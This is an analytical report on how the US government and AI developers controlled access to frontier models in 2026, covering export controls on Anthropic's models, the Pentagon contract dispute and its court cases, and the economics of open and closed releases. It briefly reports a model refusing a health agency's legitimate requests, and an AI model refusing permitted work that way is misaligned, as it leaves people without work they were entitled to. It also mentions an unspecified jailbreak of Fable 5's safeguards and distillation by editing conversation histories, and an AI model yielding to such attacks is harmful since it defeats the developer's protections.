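In April 2026 Anthropic gave a preview of a model called Mythos to a small group of industry partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It called the programme Project Glasswing. Anthropic reported that the preview had on its own found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. The partners were to use it to find and fix flaws in their systems. Anthropic widened the group in June.

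OpenAI ran a similar consortium, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, says that both developers decided which companies and agencies could take part and often included their large business customers. OpenAI also offered security specialists separate access to GPT-5.5 through Trusted Access for Cyber.

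RUSI calls these arrangements ad hoc. Some security researchers did not understand what kind of access they had received or how freely they could test the models. RUSI also asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what an organisation can do if it is excluded. A small American software firm outside the programmes had no more access to the Mythos preview than a foreign one did.

### Eighteen days in June

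On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models" within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, would use a classified test to decide which models had strong enough cyber capabilities to be covered. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developers and the government would choose together.

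An earlier draft allowed 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order ruled out using the framework to create a mandatory licence for releasing models. It also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. The government would therefore see new models first, but some domestic users who couldn't otherwise get them might also gain access.

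On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards that restrict help with sensitive cybersecurity, biology and chemistry topics (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*).

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

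Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip exporters, usually about specific customers in China. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national in the world, including those who worked for Anthropic.

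Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5.

On **26 June**, after two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counted more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5, the version meant for the public, remained unavailable.

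On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic had agreed to bring back Fable 5 with new classifiers, programs that screen requests, to block more cybersecurity tasks. The company would temporarily pass some routine coding and debugging requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It had also agreed to give the government new models and safeguards to test before release, share information about misuse, and assign resources to joint research.

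### The disputed security finding

The government and Anthropic agreed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They disagreed about how much it mattered.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the administration's side as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that a company trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that the finding could make a cyber weapon work. News reports identified the company as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and they turned to export controls only when it refused.

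Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. In a demonstration the company reviewed, the technique exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic distinguished this narrow method from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before release and found no universal jailbreak.

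Anthropic conceded that no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It relied on making successful attacks narrow or expensive and on detecting them quickly, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to support that detection. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release a new one.

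Neither side published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the finding was. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the evidence and thought the requests were ones that ordinary defenders make. This supports Anthropic on severity but does not settle whether the company refused an earlier request, which its statement of 12 June does not address. The settlement is consistent with either account, since the new classifiers may have closed a real gap, or Anthropic may have accepted them, despite the burden on legitimate programmers, to get its product back.

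### Why using a hosted model had not been an export

US export rules cover items a company sends abroad and technology it "releases" to a foreign person, for example by showing a foreign engineer a design. But BIS had long treated cloud services as outside the rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that applied this view to the remote use of software, as long as no technology or source code was transferred.

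BIS took a similar position in a 2016 rule, explaining that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release, because the technology has not been revealed. A Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat a reply to a prompt as a release of the model.

Lutnick's order applied inside the United States because of the deemed export rule. Under that rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If Anthropic gave the weights to a Canadian engineer on a temporary work visa in California, that would legally be an export to Canada. American permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

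Lutnick applied the rule to using a model as well as to receiving its weights. This made compliance much harder, because Anthropic would have had to know the citizenship and immigration status of users in the United States, not just block internet traffic from abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that Anthropic's business customers would have had to check their staff too, including people whose software sends requests to the model automatically.

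The order also covered Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the safeguards. The legal case is much stronger for restricting employees who handle the weights than for restricting customers, because those employees have access to the technology itself.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give concern about that risk a factual basis, but knows of no earlier case in which BIS used this provision to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

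The department's best argument for treating use as a release may be that use allows distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that a skilled engineer can also partly reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed export rule excludes that version.

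Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology. An answer containing information needed to develop controlled hacking software could qualify, but a contract summary could not. To justify blocking all foreign use on this basis, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute. Also, Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

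The House of Representatives had passed its bill on remote access in January 2026, which suggests that supporters thought BIS lacked the authority to control it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June. When Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, he cited BIS's new evaluation of the risk of diversion and did not concede that the department had exceeded its powers. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips has a more familiar basis, because it restricts shipments of hardware.

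### The government's part in choosing users

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part, while Semafor described them as government-approved. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step towards wider release in the following weeks. Axios reported that the company considered the government's reviews unsustainable.

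In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays the same report and says that the Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists now needed government approval. The White House answered that participation is voluntary and that it does not approve private companies' releases.

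The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a government can leave a company free to release a model to the public while deciding who gets it early. A developer that had just seen Anthropic lose its two best products for over two weeks also had reason to accept a voluntary request. Still, the claim of direct control rests on two anonymous sources. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports strong demand among companies for trusted partner status and confusion over how the programme works.

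GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September, had a narrower restriction. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classed it as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The general version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, an arrangement similar to that for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI planned to offer less restrictive safeguards to more users through Daybreak.

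More recent commitments concern how developers supervise their models. On 3 December, US officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates for implementing a voluntary accord the companies had signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The published milestones do not include criteria for who may use a model.

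### Rivalry, misuse or politics?

One reason to see these limits as a response to military rivalry is that the law Lutnick invoked is about foreign military intelligence. Officials also knew that a Chinese state group had used Anthropic's coding agent for espionage in 2025. Semafor reported that the administration was worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

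But Lutnick's order was badly designed for keeping the models from Chinese spies. It barred British and Japanese users as well as Chinese ones, which would make sense only if officials expected hackers to hide where they were. Yet the order let Americans keep using both models, and a hacker who can pose as a Briton can probably also pose as an American. That route stayed open until Anthropic disabled the models for everyone.

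Concern about misuse explains the timing better. The order followed reports of a jailbreak, and Anthropic got Fable 5 back after adding filters for cyber requests. Those filters apply to American criminals as well as foreign soldiers. Export law gave the department no power to stop the Americans, which may be why the original order covered only foreigners. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later also fits a general worry about hacking tools.

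Stopping misuse also harmed security, because defenders lost the same tools. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the shutdown hurt defenders while Chinese competitors gained ground. The partial exemption of 26 June reflected this problem by giving priority to operators of critical infrastructure.

Other observers saw a political dispute. Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the two fell out over military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans to impose similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, security alone does not explain why only Anthropic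 received an order.

The later treatment of OpenAI weakens the political explanation, since a campaign against Anthropic would not have required its main competitor to hold back a product. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been a legitimate or disproportionate response to a cybersecurity concern, but was not a deliberate attempt to cut off Europe or other allies. Still, the methods differed, as OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received a secret order with the threat of prosecution.

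Misuse is therefore the most convincing explanation for why officials wanted limits in June. The conflict with Anthropic may explain why they imposed them so harshly. Rivalry seems to have mattered more in deciding whom to trust. Officials approved American institutions first, and they worried about links to China even when the partner was in an allied country. Misuse and rivalry also overlap as explanations, because a Chinese military hacker who jailbreaks a model fits both.

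A fairer test would compare how the government treats models with similar abilities. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and whether the department had judged them all by one standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The new framework may make such comparisons harder because the NSA's threshold is classified and outsiders cannot check whether the agency applies the same one to every developer. RUSI contrasts the framework with the European Union's AI Act, which gives regulators access to models under published legal powers.

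## What access do armed forces want, and can an AI firm refuse them?

While the US government was deciding which foreigners could use American models, its armed forces were demanding fewer limits on their own use. If AI gives a military advantage, a government that denies it to rivals also wants its own forces to use it as widely as possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all his department's contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic would not accept that term in full, and the resulting dispute tested how far a developer can refuse a government that can buy from its competitors.

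### How the Pentagon adopted commercial models

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department (the Trump administration's "Department of War") signed contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Agencies have reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to Harris and Cho, writing for the Congressional Research Service. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays a report that American forces also used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

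Judge Rita Lin describes the technical arrangements in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Since March 2025 it has supplied a separate version, Claude Gov, through partner companies' platforms. Once a partner or the department has installed the model, Anthropic cannot alter it, switch it off or read the prompts. A monitoring program scores each prompt for risk but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic therefore has much less control over Claude Gov than over the hosted models it withdrew in June, and it could limit the department's use only by contract.

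The department also wanted AI for its ordinary staff. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform for its roughly three million military, civilian and contract personnel, with Google's Gemini as the first model. The department counted 1.1 million users by February 2026. That figure includes anyone who tried the platform once, so it is a poor measure of how much military work depends on these tools.

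### The two exceptions

In autumn 2025 the department began discussing with Anthropic how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. It asked the company to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic's military terms were already looser than its commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

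Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human supervision, and that a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. He also argued that AI allows surveillance on a scale that existing law was not written to address, so an agency could stay within the law and still do something Congress had never considered.

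The department replied that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces use a lawful product. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the department would have given up little by accepting the two exceptions, but it objected to letting a supplier set and interpret them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department call the company in real time if it needed an exemption. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

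Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) defends the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure whether a critical system will be available. This objection is serious for systems that soldiers rely on in combat, when there is no time to negotiate. It is weaker for domestic surveillance, where officials usually have time to consult a court or Congress.

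### The order of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department or its partners. Or he might force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Lin later pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

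Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and also barred any company that does business with the armed forces from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

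Michael set out the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a war, and cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close". By then the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had begun ending their use of Claude.

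### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. The California case concerned Section 3252 of the defence code, together with Trump's order and the ban on commercial dealings. Congress passed the section in 2010 over fears of attacks through imported technology. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.

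Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Their technical case also failed, because the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and did not rebut evidence that Anthropic could not access models already in use. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that Lin thought Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the department's misunderstanding of the technology if asked. She left the department free to choose another supplier.

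The second case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned the designation under Section 4713 of the procurement code. In April the judges refused to suspend it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war.

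On 25 September the judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised. The majority held that the company's motives did not matter under this statute, though it did not doubt its good intentions. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* explains that the case depended partly on the words "otherwise manipulate", which the majority took to mean arrange, operate or control.

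Katsas was worried about how Anthropic might build its next model, so the company's inability to change an installed model did not address his concern. A partial precedent came in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its legitimate requests. But the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Lin also noted that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

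The appeals court majority's reasoning could apply to many other suppliers, since every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

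Both rulings stand. The department may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but it may not stop them from using Claude elsewhere, and other agencies may buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

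Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities" or for anything the company refuses to do. His statement does not rule out other uses. He also said that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the two exceptions in the court record.

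### What gives a firm bargaining power

The department could punish Anthropic because it had alternatives. By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. When one developer refuses, a government loses only the difference between that developer's model and the next best one, plus the time and money needed to switch. If four firms each had an even and independent chance of refusing a demand, the chance of all four refusing would be one in sixteen. Similarly, after staff protests in 2018, Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and other companies continued the work.

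Switching from Claude was still slow. American forces used it in the Iran war after the talks had failed. In August a government lawyer said the department intended to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. A developer whose model is built into many systems can therefore cause a buyer some months of disruption, but it has little lasting power over a buyer willing to accept that.

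The government's power as a customer was also modest. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, which was less than 1 per cent of the $14 billion in annualised revenue it reported that February. The ban on dealing with defence contractors put far more revenue at risk. Anthropic told the court it could lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from those contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. Its annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May, but Lin had suspended the ban in March, so this growth does not show that the company could have withstood it. Anthropic could refuse and still prosper partly because it had many private customers and an independent court protected its access to them.

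OpenAI obtained limits that sound much like the ones Anthropic wanted. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's defence contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions. But the wording that OpenAI published in February allowed use for all lawful purposes. It barred the model from directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy requires human control, and the department can change its own policy. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff. Developers that compete for the same contract can probably get limits that the government already accepts, but will struggle to get any that it opposes.

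A refusal would be more effective if competing developers refused together. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, but neither company withdrew its models.

A single supplier would be in a much stronger position, as the government's treatment of Anthropic's Mythos model suggests. In April, while the company was formally designated a security risk, senior White House officials discussed working with it on Mythos. News reports said the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using the model. Michael said in May that Mythos was a separate matter because of its cyber abilities. Officials set the dispute aside where they had no good substitute. But they were not asking to use Mythos for either of the two disputed purposes, so the episode does not show that Anthropic could have made them accept its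 terms.

Being the only supplier makes a firm harder to replace, but it also makes the government more likely to try to compel the firm or take over its technology. Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act would have been more credible if no other company could have done the work.

### Direct control or delegation

States have faced this problem with earlier military technologies. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) argues that governments want private experts to be highly capable and obedient, but cannot maximise both. Strict control slows the experts down or drives them away, and freedom lets them build the wrong things or sell to rivals. A government's response depends on the pace of technological change and on geopolitical competition. The first makes it rely more on private skill, and the second makes it want more control.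 The paper traces the results in American policy on autonomous weapons.

| Geopolitical competition | Technological change | Expected form of control | Period in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | Joint research by the state and companies | 1990s |
| Moderate | Strong | Voluntary guidelines and self-regulation | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Strong | Moderate | Research and expertise inside the state | Mid to late 2010s |
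| Strong | Strong | Binding rules for companies, with penalties | Early 2020s |

None of these arrangements lasted, because each caused the problem that the next was meant to solve. Voluntary rules left the Pentagon with little say over powerful companies. When it tried to build its own expertise in the late 2010s, it could not compete with private employers for staff.

The evidence comes from one country and four periods, and the late 2010s fit the theory least well. Johansen and Kruck classify technological change in those years as moderate, partly because the number of AI patents levelled off. But in 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

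The events of 2026 fit the last row. Hegseth imposed a binding term on every supplier and a severe penalty on the one that refused. As the theory predicts, he gave up capability to gain control, losing a model he had just praised. The rules restricted the companies but gave the armed forces more freedom, so stricter state control over military AI does not necessarily mean tighter limits on how soldiers use it.

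### Chinese armed forces and commercial models

Chinese developers are less able to refuse. Under its military-civil fusion policy, the Chinese government directs companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology and expertise. A 2017 law also obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. A Chinese developer would have little chance of winning a retaliation lawsuit against the defence ministry like the one Anthropic won in California.

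Procurement notices give some idea of how the policy works. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups were the leading suppliers, but about three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies with no declared state ownership, many of them young. The Chinese military, like the American one, evidently buys from a wide range of private firms, so it too could replace a supplier that was reluctant or weakened by American sanctions.

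Some of this work uses open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer refuse access to any army, including its own country's. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military questions and dialogue, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen Chinese military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. The tenders do not show that DeepSeek itself took part, because a contractor can install the model without asking the company.

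The documents also omit China's most secret purchases, which may differ from those in the public notices. A tender shows that a unit wanted something, and a research paper shows that someone built a prototype, but neither establishes that troops use it or that it works. "AI-related" can cover anything from a translation program to a drone swarm. The records are good evidence that the Chinese military seeks commercial AI, but it is hard to tell from them how much fighting power it gains.

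### Military capability that spreads unnoticed

Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that policymakers have overlooked the danger from general-purpose models that armed forces already use for intelligence, surveillance and target selection. Debate about proliferation has concentrated instead on whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Any country that obtains a commercial model gets part of the military capability without buying anything that looks like a weapon, so limits on the largest training runs may come too late or cover the wrong models. The models also bring personal data from their training into military use, and an enemy could plant false material on the web for them to learn from. The paper recommends keeping military systems separate from commercial models.

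Claude Gov supports the claim that this happens out of sight, because Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. Even the developer of a closed model may not know what an army does with it. How much capability spreads is less certain. A language model does not supply satellites, drones or the software that combines their data, and the Pentagon's Maven system needed all of these before Claude could help planners choose targets in Iran. A small country can download a model, which is the easiest part to copy, but it would still need the rest.

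Separating military from commercial AI would also be expensive. The armed forces would have to train their own models or pay for versions built only for them, and these would probably lag behind the best commercial models. A government that fears a rival is unlikely to accept this separation unless the rival does too, and the rival's compliance would be as hard to verify as compliance with other limits on general-purpose AI.

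## Why do AI firms and chip makers open or close access?

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms partly because private customers supplied nearly all of its revenue. Companies also make many access decisions for commercial reasons before any government steps in. A developer can sell hosted access or give its weights away, and which pays better depends on its market position. A chip maker usually wants as many buyers as it can supply. Military rivalry makes selling to some of those buyers politically damaging, and it lets companies defend profitable policies on patriotic grounds.

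### Why keep a model closed?

A closed model lets its developer charge for every use. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economic study of release decisions, treats the choice as a trade-off between immediate revenue from selling access and faster technical progress from outside help. In its data, for-profit organisations were 14 to 18 per cent less likely to open a model.

An AI developer has to recover the cost of a model before competitors copy it. Leicht's *Cut Off* says the closest followers are six to nine months behind the leaders and reportedly owe part of their success to distilling stronger models. Suppose a hypothetical model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $300 million a month after running costs, so that it needs ten months to pay for itself. If a cheap near-copy takes its customers after six months, the developer has recovered only $1.8 billion. A developer might therefore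 screen its customers even if no government asked it to.

Compute is a second constraint. A software company can sell another licence at almost no cost, but each additional user of a frontier model occupies chips that could serve someone else. Anthropic was so short of chips in 2026 that it rented a data centre from its competitor xAI. Leicht expects the shortage to continue because efficiency gains make older capabilities cheap while the newest ones keep getting more expensive. A developer that has sold all its capacity loses little revenue when it turns a customer away.

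Developers also worry about theft of model weights, and Leicht thinks this will make them reluctant to run their best models in poorly secured data centres abroad. Liability probably also leads developers to restrict access, though there is less direct evidence for this. A developer can filter requests to a hosted model and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but it cannot recall published weights.

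Government contracts are a smaller motive than they may appear, since Anthropic's contract was worth less than 1 per cent of its revenue. The government's goodwill probably matters more, because officials can delay a release or stop one, as they did to Anthropic in June 2026. Leicht lists damage to a developer's relationship with the US government among the drawbacks of serving new foreign customers. Rivalry with China makes that damage more serious.

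### Excluding customers by ownership

Anthropic already barred users in China and certain other countries, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) went further than American law required and extended the ban to any organisation controlled through ownership from such a country, wherever it operates. This includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those countries.

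Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, so a subsidiary might use Claude to build products that ultimately serve the Chinese armed forces. It also gave a commercial reason, which was that these subsidiaries could distil its models and compete with American and allied technology companies. In the same statement, it called for strong export controls.

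A commentator quoted by TRT World called Anthropic's ban the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company. It could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, which has helped domestic developers such as Alibaba and Baidu grow, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

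Anthropic did not explain in the statement how it would check a customer's identity or owners. Nine months later, when the Commerce Department ordered it to exclude foreigners from two models, the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality. An ownership rule may therefore deter large companies with reputations and contracts to protect, but do much less to stop someone who opens an account under a false name.

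Since then Anthropic has relied more on technical barriers. In October 2026 it reported industrial-scale distillation attempts, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The company stopped users from editing conversation histories, a method of extracting the model's reasoning, and strengthened the separation between its older and newer models. These measures apply to all customers, so American researchers who edited histories for legitimate reasons can no longer do so either.

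### Why a trailing developer gives its weights away

A company behind the leader has less to lose by opening its model. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, turn this intuition into a formal model of a research race. The players may be companies or countries. Each chooses between closed (a = 0) and open (a = 1), and its position in the race is

position of i = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + the sum of Δⱼᵢaⱼ over all other players j.

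Here dᵢ is the progress that player i makes alone, δᵢ is what it gains from outsiders if it opens its own model, and Δⱼᵢ is what player i gains if player j opens its model. Outsiders might fix bugs or extend the model, and a good reputation can attract recruits. Each player tries to maximise its own position minus that of its best competitor.

If everyone else stays closed, a player gains by opening when δᵢ exceeds the resulting improvement in the best competitor's position. The answer can differ between a leader and a trailing firm. In an invented example, each firm gains 4 points from outsiders if it opens. The trailing firm's release gives the leader 1 point and the second firm 6, while the leader's release gives the second firm 12 points and the trailing firm 15.

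| | All closed | Only the trailing firm opens | Only the leader opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's position | 100 | 101 | 104 |
| Second firm's position | 90 | 96 | 102 |
| Trailing firm's position | 70 | 74 | 85 |
| Leader's margin over its best competitor | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Trailing firm's distance from the leader | 30 | 27 | 19 |

The trailing firm opens access because doing so closes 3 points of the gap. Its release helps the second firm more than itself, but the trailing firm doesn't mind as long as the second firm stays behind the leader. The leader keeps access closed because opening it would cut its margin from 10 to 2. However, the leader's release would increase total progress the most, raising the sum of the three firms' positions from 260 to 291.

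Mladenovic and colleagues also let players open their models partly, for example by publishing only the weights. That version always has at least one stable outcome, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. If players must choose between fully open and fully closed, it is computationally hard in general to tell whether any stable outcome includes a player that opens its model.

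The model's most important omission is probably revenue. A trailing firm gives up some hosted sales when it publishes its weights, although it usually has fewer to lose than the leader. The model also leaves out misuse and government rules, and it assumes that players know all the gains in advance and that the benefits of different releases simply add up. The paper calls the race winner-takes-all, but a player still benefits from finishing 27 points behind rather than 30, which would make no difference if only first place counted.

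*Open Sourcing GPTs* finds some evidence that outsiders contribute to open models: research activity among people working on language models increased significantly after Meta released LLaMA. The paper also concludes that openness does not suit every company. Small firms with few products that use the model prefer immediate revenue, and firms that dominate the market for such products gain little from outside contributions compared with what their own resources provide.

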